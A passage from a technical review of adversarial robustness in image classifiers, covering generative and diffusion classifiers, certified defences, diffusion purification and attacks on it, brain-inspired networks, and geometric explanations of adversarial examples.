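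Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, used slots in a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action. The system chooses the actions whose predicted slots come closest to those of a goal image. In one task, it pushed a T-shaped block into position in 84.7% of attempts. Over successive stages of slot training, the success rate rose as the slots separated objects more cleanly, then levelled off.

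The researchers then changed the colours, sizes and shapes in the scene. When objects changed colour, the slot model remained the most successful. A model without slots, called DINO-WM, did only moderately worse, while one trained from scratch on the task failed badly. Both the slot model and DINO-WM used features from large pretrained image networks, and Nazirjonov and colleagues think these features provided most of the robustness to changed appearance. The slot model used a newer version of the features than DINO-WM did, which may account for some of its lead. Every model failed when the objects changed shape, because this also changes how they move when pushed.

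Neither study tested a deliberate attack, so they don't show whether slots resist adversarial examples. An attacker could perturb the pretrained features before the slots form, or push part of one object into another object's slot. Slots form through a short loop, as capsule outputs do, so a convincing test would need an attack that doesn't depend on the gradient through that loop.

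## Does modelling how each class generates its inputs help?

Part-based models and slots describe more of an image than a label does, but they classify it only from what an encoder has kept. A generative classifier has to account for every pixel. It learns what images of each class look like and gives a new image the label of the class whose model fits it best. An ordinary classifier learns only the boundaries between classes, so it can ignore whatever doesn't help to separate them. If networks are vulnerable because they discard most of the input, a generative classifier should be harder to attack.

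### Choosing the best explanation

A generative classifier uses Bayes' rule to turn its models of the classes into a label:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,P(y')}$$

The likelihood $p(x\mid y)$ is how probable the image $x$ is under the model of class $y$, and $P(y)$ is how common the class is.

Suppose 3s and 8s are equally common, and an image has a log-likelihood of −100 under the model of 3s and −103 under the model of 8s. The image is $e^3\approx 20$ times as probable under the model of 3s, so the classifier gives "3" a probability of about 95%. For an image of random static, the values might be −900 and −910. Bayes' rule then gives "3" a probability of 99.995%, although the image is very improbable under both models. But the classifier also computes the likelihoods, so it can reject an image that is improbable under every class.

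### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate image generator for each of the ten digits. Each generator $G_c$ turns a short vector $z$ into a picture of digit $c$. The system classifies a new image by trying to redraw it:

1. For each digit, try 8,000 random vectors and keep the one that gives the best match.
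2. Improve that vector with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Score the digit by the squared distance between the drawing and the image, with a penalty for unusual vectors.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities, with a small constant added for every digit. If no digit fits, the constants dominate and each digit gets about 10%.

This design allows a bound on robustness. Let $d_y$ be the distance from the image to the best drawing of the correct digit, and $d_c$ the distance to the closest drawing of any other digit. If we ignore the penalty, the argument behind Sitawarin and Wagner's nearest-neighbour certificate applies, with drawings in place of stored examples. No change of length $r$ can alter the answer while

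$$r<\frac{d_c-d_y}{2}$$

The bound averaged 0.69 in Euclidean distance on the MNIST test set. It holds only if the search finds the closest drawing of each wrong digit, which Schott and colleagues checked by sampling but couldn't prove.

They then attacked the system in many ways and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. "Rounded" means the system first turns each pixel fully black or white. Without an attack, all five models had between 98.5% and 99.1% accuracy.

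| Attacker's limit | Ordinary network | Ordinary, rounded | Adversarially trained | Analysis by synthesis | Analysis by synthesis, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Max norm, 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Any change to 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Analysis by synthesis did far better than adversarial training against Euclidean attacks and attacks on a few pixels. It did very badly against the max-norm attack, which can change every pixel by up to 0.3 and so move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.4. Rounding each pixel to black or white fixed this, but rounding alone raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the same attack from 0% to 64%. Most MNIST pixels are already almost black or white, so a change of 0.3 doesn't push them past the rounding threshold of 0.5. Rounding also made the Euclidean result worse,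 probably because an attacker can flip a pixel from black to white by moving it only halfway.

Many of the successful attacks produced images that looked partway between two digits. However, the search blocks the gradient, which Schott and colleagues acknowledge may have given their model an unfair advantage. To address this, they estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need only the predicted label, and designed an attack that pulls the image towards the best drawing of a wrong digit.

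A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 labelled only 54% of unmodified images correctly. Searching separately for every class also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

### Why natural images are harder

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested a different kind of generative classifier on CIFAR-10. It was a flow model, a reversible network that computes the likelihood of an image exactly. Trained on likelihood alone, it reached 56.8% accuracy. Describing an image takes thousands of bits, and knowing which of ten classes it belongs to reduces that by at most 3.3 bits, so this training does little to make the model learn the classes. Adding a penalty for wrong labels raised accuracy to 83.2% but made the likelihoods slightly worse.

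The researchers had the model reject images below a likelihood threshold, which was so strict that it also rejected 21.4% of real test images. A gradient attack designed to evade the threshold succeeded on at most 6% of images. An attack that used only the model's decisions succeeded on every image, at a Euclidean budget of about 0.13, roughly a quarter of the usual one. It started from a real image of another class and moved towards the target image, keeping the wrong label and staying above the threshold. The same attack never succeeded on MNIST.

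To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes. On MNIST, the model assigned the blends much lower likelihoods than real digits, and only 0.5% of pairs stayed above the threshold throughout the blend. On CIFAR-10, every pair stayed above it, and the blends were on average more likely than the photographs. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without passing through images to which the model assigned a low likelihood.

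They suspected that most of the variation in photographs, such as the background and the animal's pose, has nothing to do with the class. To test this, they put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but blends now had high likelihoods, as they did on CIFAR-10, so the failure can occur even when the classes are easy to tell apart.

A better fit to the data might not be enough either. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which a nearly perfect model fails. In a numerical version of their case, in 100 dimensions, 99% of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.1, and the other 1% lies inside the ball of radius 1. Class B has 0.1% of its points inside the ball and the rest far away, so a point inside the ball is ten times as likely to be A as B.

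Suppose a model gets B exactly right but spreads A evenly over the ball and shell together. The inner ball has only 0.007% of the total volume, so the model misplaces just 1% of A's probability. But inside the ball, under the model, B is about 14 times as likely as A. An attacker can take almost any example of A, move it inwards by at most 0.1, and have it classified as B. This raises the likelihood, so a likelihood threshold won't catch the change. Trained models needn't make this error, but the example shows that a good generative model isn't guaranteed to be robust.

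### Classifying by removing noise

Diffusion models generate far better natural images than the models in those tests. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, and many versions take a class label as a hint. A diffusion classifier uses the hint to compare labels:

1. Add random noise of a known strength to the image.
2. For each label, let the model estimate the clean image from the noisy one.
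3. Measure the squared distance between the estimate and the input.
4. Repeat with other noise strengths, and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the smallest average error.

In symbols, with $h$ for the model, $\sigma_t$ for the noise strength, $\epsilon$ for the random noise and $w_t$ for the weight of each strength,

$$e_y(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w_t\,\big\|h(x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\sigma_t,y)-x\big\|_2^2\Big],\qquad P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-e_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{-e_{y'}(x)}}$$

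With suitable weights, the average error gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so the classifier approximates Bayes' rule with equally common classes. However, it was more accurate with weights that depart from this theory. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 44.53% with the weights that the theory prescribes and 94.92% with the weights used to train the diffusion model.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, added a step that first adjusts the image to make it more likely under the model. They reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. That is two points above the current RobustBench leader, but with 512 test images the uncertainty is almost four points either way. They attacked the system with AutoAttack, using both exact and approximate gradients. The gradients varied little between random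 draws, which they take as evidence against gradient masking, though consistent gradients can still be misleading.

They also proved that an ideal diffusion classifier would be completely robust to common attacks. This ideal model has the lowest possible error on the training and test images together, so it has effectively memorised the test images, whereas a real model has to classify images it has never seen. The ideal model labels an attacked image by its distance from real examples, which include the unmodified original.

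Later work mostly repeats the claim that generative classifiers are robust. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists resistance to attack among their strengths, citing Chen and colleagues. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness without adversarial training, but for an ordinary classifier that uses a diffusion model's internal features. That classifier can still ignore most of the image, so its results don't test the generative approach.

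### From a limited slope to a certificate

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, looked for a proof that no later attack could overturn. Suppose that no class probability can change by more than $L$ per unit of Euclidean distance. In the worst case, the leading class loses $L$ per unit while the runner-up gains $L$, so a lead of $p_A-p_B$ can't disappear within the radius

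$$R=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2L}$$

There is no useful limit on how steeply a neural network's output can change with its input. But the diffusion classifier averages the network's output over many copies of the image with random noise added. Changing the image slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap almost completely, so their averages must be close, however sharply the network's output changes. Chen and colleagues used this to derive a value for $L$ that barely depends on the number of pixels.

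The certificate was weak. Even with $p_A=1$ and $p_B=0$, the radius is only about 0.39, and a lead of 0.5 gives half of that. On real images, the average radius was 0.0002. Ignoring the weaker noise levels raised the average to 0.156, but the researchers point out that this tightens the proof without necessarily making the classifier more robust. The formula is very pessimistic because it assumes the steepest possible slope all the way from the image to the boundary.

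Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, gave much larger radii. It needs a classifier that can label noisy images, so the diffusion classifier was adapted to do that. The best version makes one cleaned estimate of each noisy copy, then adds noise to that estimate and checks which label best helps the model recover it.

The table gives certified accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Plain smoothing uses an ordinary network trained on noisy images. DensePure cleans each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

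| Euclidean radius | Plain smoothing | DensePure | Noised diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 64.6% | 70.7% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| 1.0 | 23.0% | 37.4% | 38.2% |

At the two smallest radii, the diffusion classifier's advantage over plain smoothing comes partly from better accuracy on unmodified images (91.2% against 75.0%). But it also kept a larger share of its correct answers, 78% against 57% at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 1.0, it had no advantage over the best alternatives, since an ordinary network trained specially for smoothing reached 38.0%.

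These figures are proven, whereas the leaderboard's 84.97% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 is only an upper bound, so they can't be compared directly. The proven figures also don't confirm the 75.67% at 8/255, because that budget allows Euclidean changes of up to 1.74 and the certificate covers a different version of the classifier.

Certifying one small image in the table took 100 million runs of the network, one for each combination of 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels. (Chen and colleagues put the figure at a billion, ten times what their own formula gives.) Using 100 noise levels cuts the computation to a tenth and lowers certified accuracy by about three points. For ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, they estimated 3 million seconds per image on one graphics card, or about 35 days. Discarding unlikely classes early cut this to about 28 hours. Classifying without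 a certificate takes far less computation because eight noise levels are enough, but it still takes about 80 runs per image on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network needs one.

### Cleaning the image before classification

Diffusion purification adds noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. This is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the noise. The final decision still comes from a classifier that learned only the boundaries between classes, so purification can fail even if generative classification works.

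DiffPure, the best-known system of this type, seemed to have 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% with exact gradients and a better step size. They found that the attack couldn't make the diffusion model generate an object of another class, but some of the perturbation remained after the cleaning and caused the classifier to make mistakes.

Testing only one random cleaning also hid failures. If an attacked image fools the system in 30% of cleanings, the system will probably pass a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that tests should account for this risk from resubmission.

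Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in the gradients that earlier attacks had used (*DiffBreak*, 2024; NeurIPS 2025). Some programs ran the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels on the forward and backward passes, and others averaged over too few random draws. When they corrected these errors and accounted for repeated cleanings, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar figure, 16.8%, from a test that controlled the randomness.

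Kassis and colleagues also proved that the attack steers the diffusion model itself. The proof doesn't establish how large a perturbation this takes, so the experiments are the stronger evidence. A majority vote over several cleaned copies restored some robustness, but low-frequency perturbations then reduced robust accuracy to about 0%. These perturbations change neighbouring pixels together and so resemble natural variation. The attack limits them using a measure of perceived similarity instead of the change to each pixel, so the result isn't comparable with scores at 8/255.

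Some purifiers have done better in their inventors' tests. *TARO* (2026) found that two standard purifiers kept 0.0% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, while its own kept substantially more. But the test used only 64 images and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, whereas *DiffBreak* used up to 128 draws. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that cleaning with strong noise resisted every attack it tried, while cleaning with weak noise left only 2.2% accuracy under one of them. When the attacks themselves included strong noise, the noise destroyed the perturbation they were building, so they may have been too weak to test the defence.

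Diffusion models can also help during training, which adds no computation when the finished classifier runs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* combines adversarial training with synthetic images and trains the classifier to learn features similar to the diffusion model's. It reports consistent gains in robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

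## Does matching brains or human judgement make features robust?

Attacks that reduce an ordinary network to 0% accuracy rarely fool a person who has time to look. If this is because of how the brain represents objects, networks with more brain-like features should be harder to attack. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) adds that if they are no harder to attack, this could show that networks that process an image in a single pass are poor models of primate vision.

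People aren't completely immune to adversarial perturbations, which have had some effect on their answers in experiments that show each image only briefly. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* that the search for adversarial examples for human vision has had some success.

People have not faced the same attack as networks, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system. Researchers can only show people perturbations made for some other system. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's suggestion that biological visual systems may have adversarial weaknesses of their own, which stay hidden because individual observers are so hard to target.

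### A fixed model of early vision

One way to make a network more brain-like is to put a model of early vision in front of it. Dapello and colleagues did this in 2020 with VOneNets, which simulate V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. The simulation has three parts:

- Fixed filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and angle at one place in the image.
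- Response rules copied from two types of V1 cell.
- Random noise whose variance equals the average response, as in recordings from real neurons.

An ordinary network then learns to classify the fixed filters' output. Training can't tune these filters to textures people don't notice, but the later layers can still use any such textures that pass through.

In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added a stage that simulates the retina and the relay between the eye and the cortex, placed before a simulated V1 stage. With both stages, accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose by 18.5% relative to the ordinary network. They did not test deliberate attacks.

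Their next version did face attacks. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, call it EVNet. Its early stage first adjusts for the overall brightness $\bar x$ of the image:

$$x_{\text{adapted}} = \frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x}$$

Doubling every brightness value therefore leaves the result unchanged. The next filters compare the centre of a small area with its surroundings:

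$$w(x,y)=e^{-(x^2+y^2)/r_c^2}-k\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/r_s^2}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are distances from the filter's centre, $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the surround, and $k$ is the strength of the surround. The filter responds strongly to spots and edges. The stage then divides each response by a measure of the local contrast and adds noise.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with 64 steps of PGD in the attacked rows. All three networks use a ResNet-50.

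| Max-norm budget | ResNet-50 alone | With V1 model (VOneNet) | With both stages (EVNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

EVNet's gain is large at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but almost nothing remains at 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the PartImageNet++ experiments kept 38.1% accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. EVNet had about the same accuracy at 1/255.

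The two approaches look closer when averaged over all twelve attacks in the study, at 28.3% for EVNet and 31.3% for adversarial training. Three of the twelve attacks have budgets so small that EVNet keeps more than 62.4% accuracy, which is the adversarially trained network's accuracy without an attack. Piper and colleagues also report that EVNet, combined with a method that varies the training images, beats adversarial training on their overall robustness score, which also covers blurred images, sketches and cartoons. On the attacks alone, the combination scored 30.7%, slightly below adversarial training.

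Some of the gain may come from noise that hides the gradient. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to leave out seven VOneNets because AutoAttack could not run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the networks' robustness. However, the failed runs don't show whether the earlier estimates were too high, and Piper and colleagues did run checks for gradient masking.

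The noise in the early stage clearly matters. When Piper and colleagues removed it and strengthened the noise in the V1 stage to compensate, average accuracy under the six weakest attacks fell from 53.8% to 48.5%. Removing the entire V1 model lowered accuracy only to 51.8%.

The contrast step and the pathway that ignores colour did the most to make EVNet's responses resemble those of V1. Removing either one left accuracy under attack almost the same, at 53.5% and 54.0%, which also counts against the idea that resemblance to the brain provides the robustness.

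### Training a network to predict brain activity

The other method leaves the network's design alone and changes what it learns. Shao and colleagues call it neural guidance. They used brain scans from a public dataset in which people viewed thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity through blood flow. The procedure in the 2024 study was:

1. Choose one region of the visual cortex, and collect its responses to 9,841 photographs in one person.
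2. Train a ResNet-18 on 8,859 of these photographs to predict the region's response, and then freeze this predictor.
3. Use the predictor to estimate how the region would respond to ImageNet photographs that the person never saw.
4. Train a second ResNet-18 to do two things with the same features: name the object, from 50 classes, and reproduce the estimated brain response.

If $z_i$ is the second network's embedding of image $x_i$, its training loss is

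$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f^{t}(z_i),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\big\|f^{n}(z_i)-g(x_i)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The function $\ell$ measures errors in the predicted label. $f^t$ and $f^n$ are the output layers for the label and the brain response, $g$ is the frozen predictor, and $\alpha$ sets how much the brain response counts.

Shao and colleagues trained seven networks, each guided by a different region along the ventral visual stream, the brain's most important route for recognising objects. Robustness to PGD attacks tended to be greater when the guiding region was further along the stream. Guidance from V1 and the next area, V2, helped about equally. V4, an intermediate area, helped more, and the later regions LO, VO and PHC helped more still. TO, a region near the temporal lobe, gave the largest gain. Guidance from a predictor with random weights or from brain responses to the wrong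 images gave no such gain.

The same ranking appeared under AutoAttack and when the features were used to write captions. It also appeared on CIFAR-100, though with smaller gains, and scans from three other people showed a similar pattern. The effect is therefore probably real, but TO's place at the top of the ranking is less certain. TO is known mainly for its sensitivity to motion, and its lead may partly reflect better data, since its recordings were less noisy and easier to predict than those of other regions.

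It is also unclear how guidance compares with adversarial training, because none of the 16 networks in the 2024 comparison had trained on attacked images. Shao and colleagues compared guidance with weight decay instead. Both methods made the loss change more gradually around each image, but when the loss was equally smooth, the guided networks resisted perturbations made against an ordinary network better than the weight-decay networks did.

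### Does coarse detail explain the gains?

Adversarial perturbations often consist of fine texture, so guidance might work simply by making a network use coarser detail. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested this on the seven guided networks and their controls. They measured detail in cycles per image, the number of times a pattern of light and dark stripes repeats across the picture. The two ranges that mattered most were very coarse detail, below 3.5 cycles, and a band from 28 to 56 cycles, called the human channel because people recognise objects poorly when noise covers it.

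An attacker with a limited budget changes whatever the network is most sensitive to. The researchers therefore split each successful perturbation into its frequencies to see which ones the network used. Networks with more of the perturbation in the human channel were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for very coarse detail and −0.81 for the finest detail.

To test whether these preferences cause robustness, the researchers trained new networks without brain data and changed 30% or 50% of the training images. In the changed images, they kept a chosen band of spatial frequencies intact and scrambled the positions of the stripe patterns at other frequencies. This destroys shapes outside the band but keeps the amount of each frequency.

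The new networks learned to use the chosen band, but those that favoured the human channel became easier to attack, and changing more of the images made them even more vulnerable. Favouring coarse detail improved robustness slightly at best, even though it shifted the networks' preferences much further than guidance had. Favouring both bands left the networks less robust than the ordinary network. The new networks' features also showed little or no increase in similarity to the brain's.

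The preference for certain frequencies is therefore probably a by-product of guidance. Shao and colleagues suggest that guidance helps because the brain arranges images of the same kind of object into compact groups that are easy to separate. They also acknowledge that changing the training images may imitate the brain poorly, because the brain's preferences for coarse or fine detail may come from its wiring.

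### Are more human-like networks more secure?

In the human channel work, the property that correlated almost perfectly with robustness did harm when the researchers imposed it, so correlations of this kind can mislead. A much larger study by Hoak and colleagues relies entirely on correlations. It compared the accuracy of 118 image networks under AutoAttack with their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library for comparing networks with primate vision.

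Average scores predicted robustness weakly. Similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the lowest attack strength and had no significant relation to robustness at the two higher ones. Performance on distorted or unusual images was the strongest predictor, explaining up to 27%.

Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors of robustness. Two measured how well a network's features predicted V1 and V2 recordings made while the animals viewed textures. Others used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama covered in broccoli, and recorded whether the network named the shape or the texture. These tests give higher scores for choosing the shape, so the positive correlation means that networks relying on shape were more robust. Hoak and colleagues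 conclude the opposite, that a preference for texture over shape indicates robustness.

But relying on shape, as humans do, may not be enough to make a network robust. Piper and colleagues found that removing EVNet's colour pathway greatly increased its preference for shape but did not make it more robust. Its average accuracy under weak attacks fell from 53.8% to 46.7%, and its accuracy on unmodified images fell by a similar proportion.

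The 118-network study also used attack budgets no higher than 1/255, because Hoak and colleagues wanted the networks' accuracies to differ rather than all fall to zero. EVNet's results show that a ranking at 1/255 may be a poor guide to accuracy at 4/255.

### Are robust networks more human-like?

If robustness and brain-like features went together, adversarial training should make networks more like brains. Qian, Geisler and Wei tested this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), using neural recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images in eight classes. For each pair of classes, such as boats and cars, they found the direction in the recordings that best separated the two. An image's position along that direction shows how clearly it looks like a boat rather than a car. They did the same with each network's embeddings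 and measured how well the two sets of positions agreed, image by image.

The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for 43 ordinary networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks had a correlation of 0.69 with one another, so the training had made them similar to each other but not to the monkeys. The study used only 100 neurons from each animal, which limits its precision, but it shows no sign of the expected improvement.

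*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found the opposite with people. It trained a decoder to convert fMRI scans into embeddings from the image encoder CLIP, and the decoder worked better when CLIP had been adversarially trained. Both results can be true. An embedding may be easier to predict from brain activity because it leaves out fine patterns that the brain doesn't respond to, even if it separates boats from cars differently than the brain does.

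The disagreements Reznik and colleagues found between robust classifiers and people also concern where the boundaries between classes lie. The two classifiers in each pair had to average 50% agreement with people, but one could have scored far higher than the other. In a simulation where one classifier shared people's categories, it matched about 86% of their choices. None of the four real classifiers exceeded 51.3%. Even on pictures where all ten viewers chose the same label, average agreement stayed between 45.3% and 54.5%. Among the 17 other robust networks, those with higher accuracy under attack were not significantly closer to people, though this sample is small and narrow, since all 17 rank highly.

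Resistance to small perturbations and agreement with people are therefore different properties, and the evidence supports only a weaker form of the argument from human vision. Guidance from later visual regions does seem to make networks harder to attack, but nobody has shown that it can replace adversarial training. The data are probably one limit, because the scans record responses to ordinary photographs and so contain no direct information about how the brain responds to an attacked image. The predictor that extends them to new photographs is an ordinary ResNet-18, which may rely on the same fragile patterns as any other. Recording brain responses to the same pictures with and without an attack, and training networks on both, would test the idea more directly.

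## Why has no representation solved the problem?

Most alternatives to dense features still depend on an encoder that turns pixels into codes, concepts or parts, and attackers have usually succeeded by fooling that encoder. Changing the format of the encoder's output does little to prevent this. It also doesn't remove other obstacles to robustness, some of which would affect any classifier that learns from examples.

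### Concepts that cover too many images

Starting from random static, an attacker can adjust the pixels until an ordinary network is confident that it shows a cat, though a person still sees only static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that networks are vulnerable because each of their concepts includes an enormous number of such images. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as

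$$\text{PM}=\{x\in[0,1]^D \;:\; p(c\mid x)>p_0\}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the image, $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the class, and the threshold $p_0$ is usually 0.9. The definition involves only inputs and answers, so it applies just as well to a classifier that uses a codebook or logical rules.

Nobody can list all these images, so the researchers sampled them. They started from random noise, followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class, and stopped as soon as it passed the threshold. They then measured how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

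$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of $D$ perpendicular directions. The ratio is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one direction has almost all of it.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that drops to 0% under attack, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Another estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

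The same thing happened with CLIP, which matches pictures to text. The researchers collected images that matched a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as well as real photographs usually match simple captions. The ratio was above 135,000, and it was just as high for the meaningless phrase "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". All the images looked like noise. So the variety of real bedrooms doesn't explain why these sets are so large.

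To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a concept as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the space of images. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is on average about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius. In each direction where the ellipsoid is flat, the attacker has to close the whole gap, which contributes 1/6 on average. In the other directions, the attacker only has to reach the ellipsoid's edge. With $D=3072$ and the radii they chose, the squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

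They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. More robust networks tended to have lower ratios, and the most robust had a ratio of about 250. As the ratio fell, the squared distance from random noise to the concept rose from nearly zero to about 600. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

### Is low dimension necessary?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network can't be robust unless its concepts have about as few dimensions as human concepts. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the sets of inputs a network assigns to each concept are large.

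In the ellipsoid model, the distance depends on the radius as well as the dimension. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with $R=1$ would be at a squared distance of about 470, almost as far as a flat one. The participation ratio doesn't measure this effect, because shrinking a set equally in all directions leaves the ratio unchanged. The model also doesn't reproduce real attacks, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and the usual max-norm budget allows at most 1.74.

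The results for the 18 networks also have problems. The sampling starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops at the first image the network classifies confidently. Samples that move only a short distance keep most of the noise's variation, which almost guarantees a high ratio. The 90% confidence threshold affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks often classify test photographs with 95% confidence or more, but robust ones typically have 60% to 70% confidence even when they are right. The threshold therefore excludes typical photographs for the robust networks only, which could lower their ratios.

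One of the 18 networks has 43.21% robust accuracy even though its ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so moderate robustness is possible with concepts that vary in almost every direction. None of the networks was trained specifically to reduce this variation. Training a network to reduce it, without adversarial training, and then attacking that network would test whether lower dimension makes a network robust.

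Photographs are also an imperfect substitute for everything a person would recognise. People can recognise a truck in a sketch, in the wrong colours or through heavy noise. Adding noise with as much total variance as the photographs, spread evenly over all directions, would raise their ratio from 10 to about 40, still far below 3,060. A better sample of what people recognise would therefore probably narrow the gap without closing it, though nobody has sampled everything people recognise directly.

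The most robust networks show some agreement with people. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. However, the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance, so having fewer dimensions doesn't ensure that they are the right ones.

### Errors are never far away in many dimensions

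Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. A small network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Yet an attack that started from random points on the inner sphere and moved along its surface found misclassified points at an average distance of only 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

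They proved that every classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere has errors within an average distance of roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the bell-curve function from randomised smoothing. With $n=500$, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. The classifier has to make ten thousand times fewer mistakes to double the distance. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives related bounds that hold whatever the shape of the boundary between classes, and extends the analysis to images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

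The limit for spheres applies only if the classifier makes some errors and the data cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly. A better representation can remove the errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that squares its internal features, which lets it represent the correct boundary exactly. With 50 million examples, it learned a boundary with no errors. With one million examples, it made no mistakes in 20 million random tests, but its boundary was wrong in most directions and an attacker could find errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also solves the task, using features computed from the distances between data points.

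Photographs don't cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly either. If they behaved like points on a sphere in 20 dimensions, an error rate of 1% would allow a distance of 0.52, which is hardly a restriction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the sphere result a warning about geometry and concludes that it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

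### Robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, considered two classes whose examples scatter around opposite centres, $\theta$ and $-\theta$, in $d$ dimensions. They chose the amount of scatter so that a single labelled example is enough to reach 99% accuracy. To resist a max-norm attack with budget $\varepsilon$, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

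$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

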